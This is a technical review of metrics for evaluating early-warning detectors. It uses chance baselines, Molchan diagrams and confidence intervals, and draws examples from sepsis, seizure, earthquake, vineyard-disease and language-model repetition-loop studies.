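With so many scores available, *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* asks what a score should do at all. The study, first released in October 2025 and presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, defines nine properties and checks 37 existing metrics against them by proof. No metric satisfies all nine. Three of the properties concern timing and redundant alerts:

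| Property | What it requires | Metrics that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant alarms | A further, separate alarm during an event already detected lowers the score | None |
| Alarm timing | If the number of alarms and alerted steps is equal, an earlier first alarm scores higher | The Numenta score and average detection delay; two point-adjusted variants at some settings |
| Early bias | Moving an alerted step earlier within the event raises the score, if this adds no alarms | Two range-based recall measures |

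A score can have a good reason to fail a property. One of the other six properties requires the score to rise when a system alerts on more steps of an event without raising more alarms. Event recall is designed not to rise in this case, because extra days of the same warning may not help the recipients. The study also assumes that the labels are correct and that every alarm has a downside, and it treats event detection, where only whole events matter, as a separate task.

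The study proposes a new score, LARM, that satisfies all nine properties. Each detected event earns less than one point, and every extra alarm during the event halves its points. LARM averages these points over all events, then subtracts at least two points for each false alarm. If the analyst treats the warning windows as the labelled stretches, C scores 0.49 and B scores −2.01, while a system that never alerts scores 0. B warns of three events out of four, so few recipients would agree that it is worse than no system.

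A second version, ALARM, adds a setting for how many false alarms one detected event can offset. At the default of two, C still leads, 2.98 to 2.66. B overtakes C only if the setting is six or more. Formal properties can rule out some perverse scores but can't determine how much a false alarm matters.

### One number or several

A single score is hard to avoid in a competition such as the sepsis challenge, which had to rank 88 teams. Publishing the scoring rule in advance at least stopped entrants from choosing whichever metric suited them. A single score can also guide training. *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, 2019) proved that maximising a utility like the challenge's is equivalent to minimising a weighted count of wrong decisions. Each hour's weight is the gain from the correct decision, and developers can use these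 weights in an ordinary training method.

Training a model on the score also builds the score's value judgements into it. Under the challenge's weights, a missed alert three hours after onset counts twice as much as one six hours before. The expected-cost formula is also a single score, but its weights are sums of money that a grower or hospital can check, whereas few people could say whether 0.11 is the right weight for a false alarm.

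A single score can also hide bad results on one component behind good results on another. A detector can make up for a missed event with earlier alerts for other events, but those alerts don't help the people harmed by the missed one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in systems trained by trial and error, illustrates why the components are worth seeing separately. Its fastest detector raised an alarm an average of 49 steps after the unfamiliar conditions began, against 109 for the next fastest, but it often wasn't the best at ranking abnormal steps above normal ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends considering both speed and ranking.

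Researchers continue to propose new single scores, for example in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). *DQE* divides the time around each anomaly into three regions, scores each differently and combines the results over all thresholds. *The Hiremath Early Detection (HED) Score* (2026) rewards a detector for how far its estimated probability of an anomaly after onset rises above its average before onset. This stops a detector that always gives a high probability from getting credit for speed. But a system that correctly raises its estimate before onset also raises its own baseline and loses credit, so the score can penalise early warning.

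Organisers who need a single score can still publish event recall, lead times and false alarms for every entry. A hospital with few staff to answer alerts could then rank the entries by its own priorities.

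## Comparing a system with chance when events are few

The five-day timer catches all four events in the 100-day timeline only because its alerts cover almost every possible onset. Event recall means little without knowing what share of the time the alerts cover. With only four events, even a system whose alerts cover little of the record may have caught them by chance.

### What random alerts would catch

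An alert on day a is a valid warning of any event that begins between day a + W and day a + M. With W at three days and M at seven, System B's alerts on days 14 and 15 point to days 17–22. B's other three pairs of alerts also point to six days each, so together they cover 24 of the 100 days, although B was in alert on only eight. The covered share is

τ = (days on which an onset would count as predicted) / (all days)

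If the alerts have nothing to do with the events, and an event is equally likely to begin on any day, it falls on a covered day with probability τ. Random alerts that cover 24% of the time therefore catch 24% of events on average. If the N events also begin independently of one another, the probability of catching at least h of them by luck is

P = Σ C(N, k) × τᵏ × (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = h to N

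where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from N. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* uses this formula for epileptic seizures, with the share of time under warning as τ. For B, it gives 4 × 0.24³ × 0.76 + 0.24⁴ = 0.045.

| System | Days covered | Events caught | Average catch by luck | Probability of doing at least as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
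| A | 26 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 24 | 3 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.045 |
| C | 18 | 2 of 4 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Five-day timer | 93 | 4 of 4 | 3.7 | 0.75 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a result as good as B's, but it would often produce one as good as C's and usually one as good as the timer's. The 0.045 means that about one in 22 useless systems with the same coverage as B would do as well, not that B has a 0.045 probability of being useless. A developer who tries 22 such systems should therefore expect to find one that matches B.

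The calculation also accounts for the length of the warning window, since a longer window makes it easier to catch events by chance. Extending M to 15 days made B's mean lead time look longer, but it also increases B's coverage from 24 days to 52. B still catches three events, and the probability of doing so by chance rises to 0.34.

With very few events, no result can rule out luck. At 24% coverage, a system has a 0.058 probability of catching both of two events by luck, so even a perfect record would not meet the usual 5% limit. To fall below that limit at the same coverage, a system must catch at least 3 of 4 events, 6 of 10 or 15 of 40.

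### The Molchan diagram

Seismologists plot the same two quantities against each other in the Molchan diagram. The horizontal axis is τ, and the vertical axis is n, the share of events missed. A system that never alerts is at the top left (τ = 0, n = 1), and one that always alerts is at the bottom right (τ = 1, n = 0). Random alerts fall on average on the diagonal between them, where n + τ = 1, and systems with skill fall below it. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, measure skill as

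H = 1 − (n + τ)

which is event recall minus coverage. H is 0.51 for B, 0.32 for C, 0.07 for the timer and −0.26 for A.

Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve from top left to bottom right. The area above the curve is the area skill score, which is 0.5 for random alerts (*Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, 2025). *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008) shows that the curve is a receiver operating characteristic curve turned upside down, with time covered in place of the false positive rate.

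Molchan also derives where on the curve to operate. If each missed event costs a and each day of alarm costs b, the best rule is to alert whenever the expected number of events per day, given the latest data, is at least b / a. If a is €10,000 and b is €200, the threshold is 0.02 expected events per day. H gives the same weight to a percentage point of recall as to a percentage point of coverage, whatever the costs.

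*A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) adds a line below the diagonal that random alerts would reach no more than 5% of the time. The line comes from the binomial formula above, so it suits a threshold chosen in advance. An analyst who picks the best point on the curve after seeing the results needs a stricter limit. Molchan notes that for random alerts, the highest H on the curve follows the distribution of the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. With four events, H then has to reach about 0.57 to meet the same 5% limit. If B's threshold had been chosen as the best one for the same 100 days, the probability of doing as well by luck would be 0.09 instead of 0.045.

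The diagonal sometimes ends too low to be a fair reference for random predictions. In the telephone data, even constant predictions catch only 63% of failures, so the reference should end at 37% missed. The 3% precision of constant predictions is equally useful as a floor for judging other precision figures. The most precise rule that Weiss and Hirsh learned had a precision of 90%, thirty times the floor, but caught only 4.4% of the failures.

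### Events that follow the seasons

An earthquake alarm covers an area as well as a period, so the analyst has to decide how to measure coverage. Suppose that half of a region has 90% of its earthquakes. A permanent alarm in that half covers 50% of the area and catches 90% of the earthquakes, which looks like skill but only repeats what the map of past earthquakes shows. Molchan proves that random alarms fall on the diagonal in every case only if each part of the region counts in proportion to its event rate:

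τ = Σ (λᵢ / λ) × τᵢ

Here λᵢ is the event rate in part i, λ is the total rate, and τᵢ is the share of time under alarm in that part. The permanent alarm then has 90% coverage and no skill.

A seasonal reference uses parts of the year instead of parts of a region. Suppose 90% of a crop's disease events begin in a 90-day growing season, and a system's alerts cover 60 days of a 360-day year, all in that season. The system catches seven of ten events.

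| Reference | Expected recall by luck | Probability of at least 7 of 10 by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Events equally likely all year | 60 / 360 = 17% | 0.0003 |
| Events follow the season | 0.9 × 60 / 90 = 60% | 0.38 |

In the vineyard study, a rule based only on the calendar month caught six of the eight test events. The system may therefore do no more than identify summer, even though it seemed almost certain to have skill.

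The analyst should estimate the seasonal rates from earlier years, since rates from the test year would include the events used to test the system. These estimates are uncertain when events are few, and Molchan and Romashkova show that this makes both H and the probability of success by luck uncertain too. A grower with records from two past seasons can say roughly which months are risky, but not much more.

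### Events that come in clusters

Clustered events violate the assumption that events are independent. If the four events in the timeline were really two pairs, and a system always caught or missed both events of a pair, its probability of catching all four by luck at 24% coverage would be 0.24² = 0.058, rather than the 0.003 given by the formula for four independent events.

A rule can also exploit clusters without any insight into their cause. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) tried such a rule on a worldwide catalogue. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. To exclude ordinary aftershocks, they counted a success only if no larger earthquake had struck nearby in the previous 21 days. The rule caught 85 of the 2,013 earthquakes from 2000 to 2004.

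To test the rule against chance, Luen and Stark held the alarms and the earthquakes' locations fixed and shuffled the earthquakes' times in 1,000 trials. The most successes in any trial was 48, so the rule passed the test easily. It would have looked even better against a cruder reference in which earthquakes were spread evenly over the globe and the study period. The alarms covered less than 0.04% of that combined space and time, so evenly spread earthquakes would have produced less than one success on average.

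Luen and Stark conclude that the test is bad, because it treats the alarms as fixed although different earthquakes would have set off different alarms. They advise comparing a new system with a simple rule like this one on the real record. They give the example of weather forecasts, which have little value if they are no better than predicting that tomorrow will be like today. Their advice holds even if the test gave the right answer, as one could argue it did, since earthquakes do cluster and the rule does predict some of them.

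A common alternative is to remove the clusters first, usually by deleting smaller earthquakes that follow a larger one. Luen and Stark warn that results are sensitive to how analysts do this, and that the remaining earthquakes are unlikely to be random in the way the tests assume. Requiring an event-free gap has a similar effect, because it sets a minimum time between onsets.

Luen and Stark also discuss a method that predicted four of the five Pacific earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 1992 and 1997. Kossobokov and colleagues, who tested it, put the probability of this happening by luck below 1%. Their calculation weighted areas by past earthquakes but ignored clustering in time. By the binomial formula, a probability below 1% implies a coverage of at most about 22%. The claim depended on a single earthquake, because one more miss at that coverage would have raised the probability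 to about 7%.

### Random predictors in epilepsy research

Around 2000, several groups reported that they could predict epileptic seizures from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). In *The seizure prediction characteristic* (2003), Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues proposed a standard way to check such claims. An alarm starts a prediction horizon, the time a patient or device needs to respond. An occurrence period follows, and the alarm is correct only if a seizure begins within it. In the notation of the timeline, the horizon lasts W and the occurrence period lasts M − W.

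They compared each method with two predictors that ignore the EEG. With F false alarms per hour and an occurrence period of S hours, these catch

random alarms: 1 − e^(−F × S)

evenly spaced alarms: F × S, up to a maximum of 1

At one false alarm per hour and an occurrence period of 50 minutes, random alarms catch 57% of seizures and evenly spaced alarms catch 83%. A method that catches 80% at these settings would therefore do worse than evenly spaced alarms.

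Winterhalder and colleagues tested a method that compares the current EEG with a stretch recorded far from any seizure. Their data covered 582 hours and 88 seizures in 21 patients. With an occurrence period of 30 minutes, the method caught 21% of seizures at one false alarm per day and 42% at 3.6 per day. Random alarms at the higher rate would catch 7%, so the method was clearly better than chance. It was still far from useful, because patients like these have about three seizures a month in ordinary life. At 3.6 false alarms per day, at least 97% of alarms would be false.

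Silencing rules complicate the comparison with chance. Suppose a method raises one false alarm per hour and then stays silent for the 30-minute occurrence period. The formula for random alarms gives a 39% chance of catching an event, but it allows alarms to overlap. These alarms can't overlap, so they cover half the time and the correct figure is 50%. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* (2024) excludes the silent periods from the monitored time, which doubles the rate to two false alarms per hour, and the formula then gives 63%. Measuring the covered time directly avoids the problem.

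A random predictor based on false alarms can also be too easy to beat. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* takes the random predictor's success rate from the false-alarm rate, then calculates the probability of catching at least n of N seizures. System B has one false alarm in 100 days, covering six days, so random alarms at that rate would catch about 6% of events. The probability of catching three of four by luck falls from 0.045 to less than 0.001. But this random predictor raises only as many alarms as B raises falsely, which is about a quarter of B's total. Matching the total coverage is fairer, though the two methods give similar results when nearly all alarms are false.

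Even with equal coverage, a test can reject randomness for a predictor that has no foresight. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, point out that the formulas assume alarms occur independently and at a constant average rate. A seizure changes the EEG for some time afterwards, which can change how often alarms occur. A low probability may then mean only that the alarm rate varies. They also found that when alarms were far apart on average, one such test rejected random predictors more often than its stated error rate.

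Andrzejak and colleagues recommend generating artificial alarm sequences by computer. These share chosen features with the real alarms, such as their dependence on the time since the last seizure, but are otherwise random. The analyst scores the real alarms and many artificial sequences in the same way and checks how often an artificial one does as well. Researchers have used several such references:

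| Reference | What it keeps | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms with equal coverage | share of time under warning | skill that comes only from daily cycles or clusters |
| Shuffled gaps between seizures | the alarms, and the lengths of the gaps | an effect of seizures on later alarms |
| Artificial alarm sequences | the seizures, and chosen features of the alarms | any pattern the analyst did not keep |
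| Seizure times matched by time of day | the daily cycle | slower cycles and changes in seizure rate |

*Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* combines three checks: a random predictor, shuffled seizure times and a comparison at equal time in warning. Meisel et al. (2020) tested forecasts from wristband sensors on 69 patients, using artificial seizure times matched by time of day. The forecasts were better than chance in 43% of patients, and time of day alone did not seem to explain the result.

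A forecast based on a patient's own history can be harder to beat than any of these. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Necessary for seizure forecasting outcome metrics*, forecast the probability of a seizure each day as the share of the previous 90 days with a seizure. They compared this moving average with perfect forecasts in shuffled order, using the diaries of 3,994 patients and wristband records of 2,350 others. The moving average did at least as well on every measure. Shuffling removes any change in a patient's seizure rate over time, which the moving average follows. A model can therefore beat shuffled forecasts merely by giving higher probabilities during months when the patient has more seizures.

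Chang, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous evaluation of five models for e-diary-only seizure forecasting*, found that none of the five more elaborate models beat the moving average. Brain recordings don't guarantee better forecasts either. In *Rhythms in Longitudinal Thalamic Recordings are Linked to Seizure Risk*, two models based on recordings from deep in the brain had lower AUROCs (0.56 and 0.63) than a model based only on cycles in the seizure diary (0.65).

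These studies scored daily or continuous forecasts, but the same reference works for alerts. The analyst sets a threshold on the moving average so that its alerts cover as much time as the system's, then compares how many events each one catches.

### How uncertain event recall is

Beating a reference on the test data doesn't show how well a system will do on future events. The sample size for event recall is the number of events, which is only four in the timeline.

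The usual margin of error fails with so few. For 7 of 8 events it gives 88% ± 23%, which goes above 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, stays within the possible range. For an observed recall p and N events, its limits are

(p + z² / 2N ± z × √(p(1 − p) / N + z² / 4N²)) / (1 + z² / N)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Events caught | Event recall | 95% Wilson interval |
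|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 (System C) | 50% | 15–85% |
| 3 of 4 (System B) | 75% | 30–95% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 41–93% |
| 7 of 8 | 88% | 53–98% |
| 60 of 80 | 75% | 65–83% |

The best vineyard models caught seven of eight events and the calendar rule six, so their intervals overlap almost completely. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two systems are equal, because both faced the same events and an easy event helps both. A paired comparison uses only the events that one system caught and the other missed. If the systems are equally good, each of these events is equally likely to have been caught by either one. B and C differ on a single event, which is almost no evidence about which is better.

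A two-sided probability below 5% requires at least six events that only one system catches, even if it is the same system every time (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03). When a reference has caught six of eight events, even a perfect model can catch only two that the reference missed. The test year was therefore too short to show by event recall that any model beats the calendar.

False-alarm rates have the same problem. Winterhalder and colleagues say that checking a limit of one false alarm per day takes at least 24 hours of seizure-free data. Even with that much data, if false alarms come at random, a system with a true rate of three per day has a 5% chance of raising none.

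### Resampling patients, sites and seasons

The Wilson interval assumes independent events, but events from one patient tend to resemble each other. If each patient has m events, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two events in the same patient, the effective number of events is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a system catches 30 of 40 seizures, five from each of eight patients. If ρ, the correlation between outcomes for seizures in the same patient, is 0.5, the 40 seizures carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for recall widens from 60–86% to about 48–91%.

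Analysts rarely know ρ, so they often use the bootstrap instead. They draw patients at random with replacement until the sample has as many patients as the original, keeping each patient's events, alerts and monitored hours together. They recalculate recall and false alarms, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range of the middle 95% of results. To compare two systems, they score both on each sample and record the difference. The unit drawn should be the largest one within which outcomes are related, which may be a hospital, a vineyard or a season. The bootstrap doesn't cover the variation between training runs that the fusion study found, because measuring that requires retraining the model.

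In their study of TriDrive, Wang and colleagues resampled drivers in this way. Adding features from a public face-tracking program raised AUPRC during assisted driving by 0.076, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.187. The interval is wide, as expected when only 32 moments in that part of the test called for a warning, so the true gain could be negligible or very large. This was also one of several comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one interval excludes zero by luck. Wang and colleagues make no firm claim about performance at ten alerts per hour, because the systems caught too few of the 32 moments at that setting.

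Bootstrap resamples contain only outcomes already in the data. If a system catches all four of its events, every resample has a recall of 100%, and the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval for four of four is 51–100%. With one vineyard and one test year, the data cover only one season, so neither method can estimate how much recall would change in a wetter year.

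## Studies that scored the same systems both ways

A stricter score can lower every system's results without changing which system is best. Lower results matter to a hospital deciding whether to use any system, but a hospital choosing between two needs to know whether their ranking changes. Studies of sepsis, epileptic seizures, language models and vineyard disease include cases where the results only fell, cases where the ranking changed, and cases where the metrics agreed. A ranking can also change just because one system runs at a lower threshold, so a reversal means little unless the false alarms are reported for both systems.

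### Sepsis alerts

Scores for the sepsis model that Epic Systems supplies to hospitals depend heavily on which predictions they include. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the original version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and caught 33% of those with sepsis, with a precision of 12%. When Kamran and colleagues left out late predictions, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.62, or to 0.47 with the strictest cut-off.

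These lower scores are for a single model, so they can't show whether leaving out late information changes how models rank. It could, if two sepsis models depend on that information to different degrees. The scores also don't compare time steps with events, because both studies count each stay once.

Epic has since updated the model, and the 2026 evaluation in four health systems found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for the new version. The difference from the earlier 0.63 doesn't show how much the update helped, because the 2026 study scored every prediction separately, with a four-hour horizon and different patients.

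The ranking did change in another study of the updated model. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, used records of 85,160 hospital stays from NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital group that was considering the Epic score as a trigger for its sepsis alerts. They compared the score with a set of decision trees that they trained themselves. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.826 and the trees had 0.806.

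They then simulated a physician assistant who covers 200 patients per shift but has time to check only M of them. Without an alert, a patient has a 10% chance of joining the assistant's list for a check, for example because another clinician asks for one. An alert raises that chance to 60%. If the list has more than M patients, the simulation chooses among them at random. With f as the share of patients who have an alert, the expected result is approximately

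share of sepsis patients checked = (0.1 + 0.5 × recall) × M / (200 × (0.1 + 0.5 × f))

Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it also adds more patients without sepsis to the list, and they compete for the same checks. For example, one threshold flags 20% of patients and has a recall of 0.66. It produces a list of 40 patients that includes 43% of the sepsis patients. If the assistant can check only 20 of the 40, about 22% of the sepsis patients get checked.

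With each model at its own best threshold, the trees reached an average of 13% more sepsis patients than the Epic model, and at most 23% more, when the assistant could check 10 to 30 patients. With so few checks possible, the best thresholds flag only a small share of patients. They flag about 5% for the trees and 8% for Epic when the assistant can check 10 patients, and about 10% for both when the assistant can check 30. AUROC also covers much lower thresholds, where the Epic model has the higher recall.

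This reversal comes from a simulation, and the 10% and 60% are estimates made with a clinician's help. The trees also had an advantage because they were trained on records from the same hospital group. The simulation counts patients checked within a shift and doesn't measure lead time, so it supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that the model with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice for a team that can answer few alerts.

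### Seizure detectors

*NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on seven collections of brain recordings, covering about 1,410 patients, 58,000 hours and 9,000 seizures. The models' task was to detect seizures. An alarm counted if it overlapped a seizure at any point, even in the seizure's last few seconds, so the results don't show whether any model can warn of a seizure in advance.

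Most of the models are foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of recordings or other time series before anyone applies them to a particular task. Kontras and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output to estimate the probability of a seizure in each 10-second window. They then scored the same probabilities in two ways. One score is the AUROC over windows. For the other, they merged consecutive positive windows into alarms and measured event recall at different rates of false alarms:

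event score = (1/3) × ∫ R(x) dx, from x = −1 to x = 2

Here R(x) is the event recall at 10ˣ false alarms per hour. The score is the average recall between 0.1 and 100 false alarms per hour, with equal weight for each tenfold increase in the false alarm rate.

The two scores ranked the models differently in all seven collections. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.72 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. The table gives averages over the seven collections for some of the models, with their rank among all 23 models in brackets.

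| Model | AUROC | Event score |
|---|---|---|
| REVE | 0.839 (1st) | 0.549 (2nd) |
| Moirai-L | 0.830 (2nd) | 0.474 (5th) |
| NeuroLM | 0.821 (3rd) | 0.553 (1st) |
| SleepFM | 0.789 (5th) | 0.487 (4th) |
| Seizure-TF | 0.763 (11th) | 0.519 (3rd) |
| NeuroGPT | 0.618 (23rd) | 0.277 (23rd) |

REVE and NeuroLM are near the top on both scores, and NeuroGPT is last on both. The rankings differ mostly in the middle, where 15 of the 23 models have an average event score between 0.40 and 0.46. Small differences there can move a model several places, so the disagreement reflected in the correlation of 0.72 may matter less to someone who only wants to find the best two or three models.

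The important exception is Seizure-TF, a specialised seizure detector that a developer would probably have dropped if they had chosen a shortlist by AUROC. It had the highest event score on one collection, TUSZ, while NeuroLM had the highest AUROC. But its developers had trained it on recordings from TUSZ, which may have helped it. Its lead in event score was also small, at 0.530 against 0.498, and its score varied by about 0.11 between the five parts of the data used for testing.

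Seizure-TF's earlier training probably makes it look better overall than it is. Without TUSZ and Siena, the two collections it had been trained on, its average event score falls from 0.519 to 0.485, while NeuroLM's rises from 0.553 to 0.577. The training does not explain the reversal, though, because it should have raised Seizure-TF's AUROC as well as its event score.

The two scores also cover different ranges of false-alarm rates. An hour contains 360 windows, so if each alarm lasts one window, one false alarm per hour is a false positive rate of about 0.3%, and 100 per hour is about 28%. AUROC covers false positive rates up to 100%. Some of the disagreement might therefore have remained if Kontras and colleagues had scored windows instead of events over the same narrow range of false-alarm rates. The study has no score that separates this effect from the effect of merging windows into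 events.

The event score also includes false alarm rates that few wards could work with. A third of it comes from rates between 10 and 100 false alarms per hour, or one every six minutes to one every 36 seconds. A hospital that can tolerate two or three false alarms a day would need to know the recall at the lowest end of the range, where the models could rank differently again.

### Repetition loops in language models

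De Negri and colleagues' study of language models does measure warning before the onset of a loop. They applied their procedure, PREWARN, to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Apertus, Llama and Mistral) and generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. In the main test data, between 3% and 9% of responses ended in a loop that lasted until the 4,096-token limit.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, located the onsets by reading each response that had reached the limit and quoting where the repeated pattern first appeared. Human reviewers then checked the test data. They confirmed 97–99% of the loops but moved the onset in 8–26% of those. For Apertus, 13 of 139 onsets were wrong by at least 256 tokens, the full width of the warning window. Ten of the 13 were too late, so some alerts raised during a loop would have counted as early warnings. The main results use the corrected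 onsets.

The onset is the first token of the first cycle, before any text has repeated, so a monitor that waits for visible repetition alerts after the onset. This is a strict rule, and a later onset would make every alert look earlier relative to it.

Each monitor is a probe that reads one of the language model's layers. With false alarms limited to 5% of healthy validation responses, the standard probe gave these results:

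| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC over whole responses | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Loops with an alert at any time | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Share of those with the first alert before onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same share for random alerts | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median time of first alert | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The probe warned before most loops in Apertus and Llama. In Mistral it found nearly all the loops, but usually after they had begun. AUROC barely reflects this difference. The probe may have been late in Mistral because the loops start sooner, which left it less text to work with. Half of Mistral's loops began within about 410 tokens, compared with about 820 for Apertus and 1,140 for Llama. De Negri and colleagues suggest that Mistral's activations may also contain little or no sign of a coming loop.

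These results depend heavily on the false-alarm budget and on the type of prompt. The table gives the share of first alerts that came before the onset, among loops with an alert:

| Test | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 1% budget | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% budget, prompts from new sources | 46% | 20% | 12% |

At the 1% budget, the probe no longer warned before most loops in any model. Early warnings also became much rarer with prompts from two new sources, although AUROC rose slightly in all three models, to between 0.999 and 1.000. The threshold was probably part of the reason. Only about 0.3% of healthy responses to the new prompts triggered an alert, far below the 5% budget, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the early warnings. The Apertus figure in the last row comes from only 24 loops.

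AUROC was also a poor guide to which layer to probe. In Apertus it was above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage, the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that were flagged, was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. The weak rank agreement of 0.33 between AUROC and early warning also uses warning coverage as the measure of early warning.

But warning coverage is also a point-wise measure. It pools the tokens from all loops, so repeated warnings about the same loop raise it. De Negri and colleagues also trained an adapted probe, which adjusts a copy of the layers below it to make the signal easier to read. In Apertus, adaptation at the same layer raised warning coverage from 19% to 52%, but the share of first alerts that came before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%. Most of the gain came from extra flags in responses that already had an early alert. The adapted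 probe would therefore be of little extra help to someone who wants to stop a response at the first alert, and it needs a second pass through part of the network.

The ranking also changes when the researchers look at first alerts. At one layer of Apertus and a budget of 1%, the standard probe with the highest validation AUROC raised 24% of its first alerts before the onset. The standard probe in the tables, which they chose by warning coverage, raised 43% before the onset. Their test AUROCs were 0.9998 and 0.9994, so choosing by AUROC would have gained 0.0004 in AUROC but lost many early warnings.

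De Negri and colleagues then altered the scores of the first of these probes to show how little AUROC constrains the timing. AUROC over whole responses uses only the highest score in each response, so shuffling the scores within each response doesn't change it, and neither does deleting all but the highest.

| Scores | AUROC | First alerts before onset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9998 | 24% |
| Shuffled within each response | 0.9998 | 96% |
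| Highest score only | 0.9998 | 1% |

No one could use the shuffled version in practice, because it moves scores from inside the loop to earlier tokens. But the table shows that a system with a response-level AUROC of 0.9998 can give almost any amount of early warning. An AUROC computed over single tokens with a forward-looking label would change when the scores moved, so the same argument doesn't apply to it.

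The choice of denominator affects the comparison with simpler monitors. The early-warning share leaves out loops with no alert, and random alerts reached only about a third of the loops. De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained rule warns much more often than random alerts. For Apertus, an untrained rule that measures repeated word sequences had an early-warning share of 30%, against 25% for random alerts. As a share of all loops, however, the figures are about 28% and 8%. The probe warned of 66% of all loops on Apertus, but on Mistral it warned of only 26%, against 20% for the repetition rule.

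Response length may also explain some of the early warnings. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after most healthy responses have ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by tracking length. Comparing the probe with random alerts doesn't test for this. A better comparison would be a rule that alerts once a response passes a certain length, chosen to meet the same false-alarm budget. The study's only length rule is applied at the final token, which is too late for a warning.

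### Daily and onset models in a vineyard

Dates can help models in the same way in a vineyard. Dimitrovski and colleagues trained some models to recognise days marked as risk days (daily status) and others to predict new events (onset), then counted events for both. All the models used weather and calendar data from the previous 30 days.

To compare them as warning systems, the researchers kept only the daily-status alerts that came on unmarked days. Each of these is a mistake under the daily label, because the day isn't a risk day. It is a valid warning if an event begins three to seven days later. The results for the 2023 test year, with averages over five training runs for the decision trees, were:

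| Model and training label | AUROC on its own label | F1 on its own label | Events caught | Alert days | Strict false-alert episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, daily status | 0.788 | 0.444 | 7 of 8 | 52 | 12 |
| Logistic regression, onset | 0.732 | 0.405 | 6 of 8 | 46 | 13 |
| Decision trees, daily status | 0.804 | 0.517 | 5 of 8 | 37 | 3 |
| Decision trees, onset | 0.755 | 0.555 | 6 of 8 | 41 | 3 |

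Neither label was consistently better. With training on onsets, the decision trees caught one more event and logistic regression caught one fewer. AUROC and F1 can't show which label is better, because the two labels mark different days as positive and the models are scored on different sets of days.

The two logistic regression models also have about the same effective lead time, 4.4 days. The onset model gave more notice of the events it caught, an average of 5.8 days compared with 5.0, but the daily-status model caught one more event.

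Among the daily-status models, the ranking depends on the metric. The decision trees had higher AUROC and F1, but logistic regression caught two more events. It also produced about four times as many strict false-alert episodes, so it may have caught more events just by alerting more often. Among the onset models, the decision trees had higher AUROC and F1, caught as many events as logistic regression and raised far fewer false alerts.

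Dimitrovski and colleagues chose every threshold to give the highest F1, a point-wise metric, on the 2022 data, and counted events at those thresholds. The event counts would have been easier to compare if they had given each model the same false-alarm budget, as in the study of language models.

They also tested onset models that used only the calendar or only the weather. These included an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), both neural networks for sequences. The simplest reference is the share of days in each calendar month of 2020–2021 that had an event three to seven days later, which requires no trained model.

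| Input and model | AUROC | F1 | Events caught | Alert days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly averages | 0.830 | 0.507 | 6 of 8 | 42 |
| Calendar, logistic regression | 0.900 | 0.562 | 5 of 8 | 31 |
| Calendar, decision trees | 0.842 | 0.495 | 6.8 of 8 | 53 |
| Calendar, LSTM | 0.902 | 0.638 | 7 of 8 | 49 |
| Calendar, TCN | 0.913 | 0.608 | 7 of 8 | 53 |
| Weather, logistic regression | 0.638 | 0.327 | 5 of 8 | 71 |
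| Weather, decision trees | 0.651 | 0.225 | 3.8 of 8 | 36 |

Both kinds of score support the study's main finding that the calendar predicts these events better than recent weather does. The two neural networks that used only calendar data scored highest on AUROC, F1 and events caught. The weather models had much lower AUROC and F1, and none of them caught more than five events on average.

Calendar-based logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.900, well above those of the decision trees and the monthly averages, but it caught fewer events than either. It also raised fewer alerts, and a lower threshold might have caught the events it missed. Even at equal thresholds, a difference of one or two events out of eight is too small to establish which model is better, given the wide Wilson intervals.

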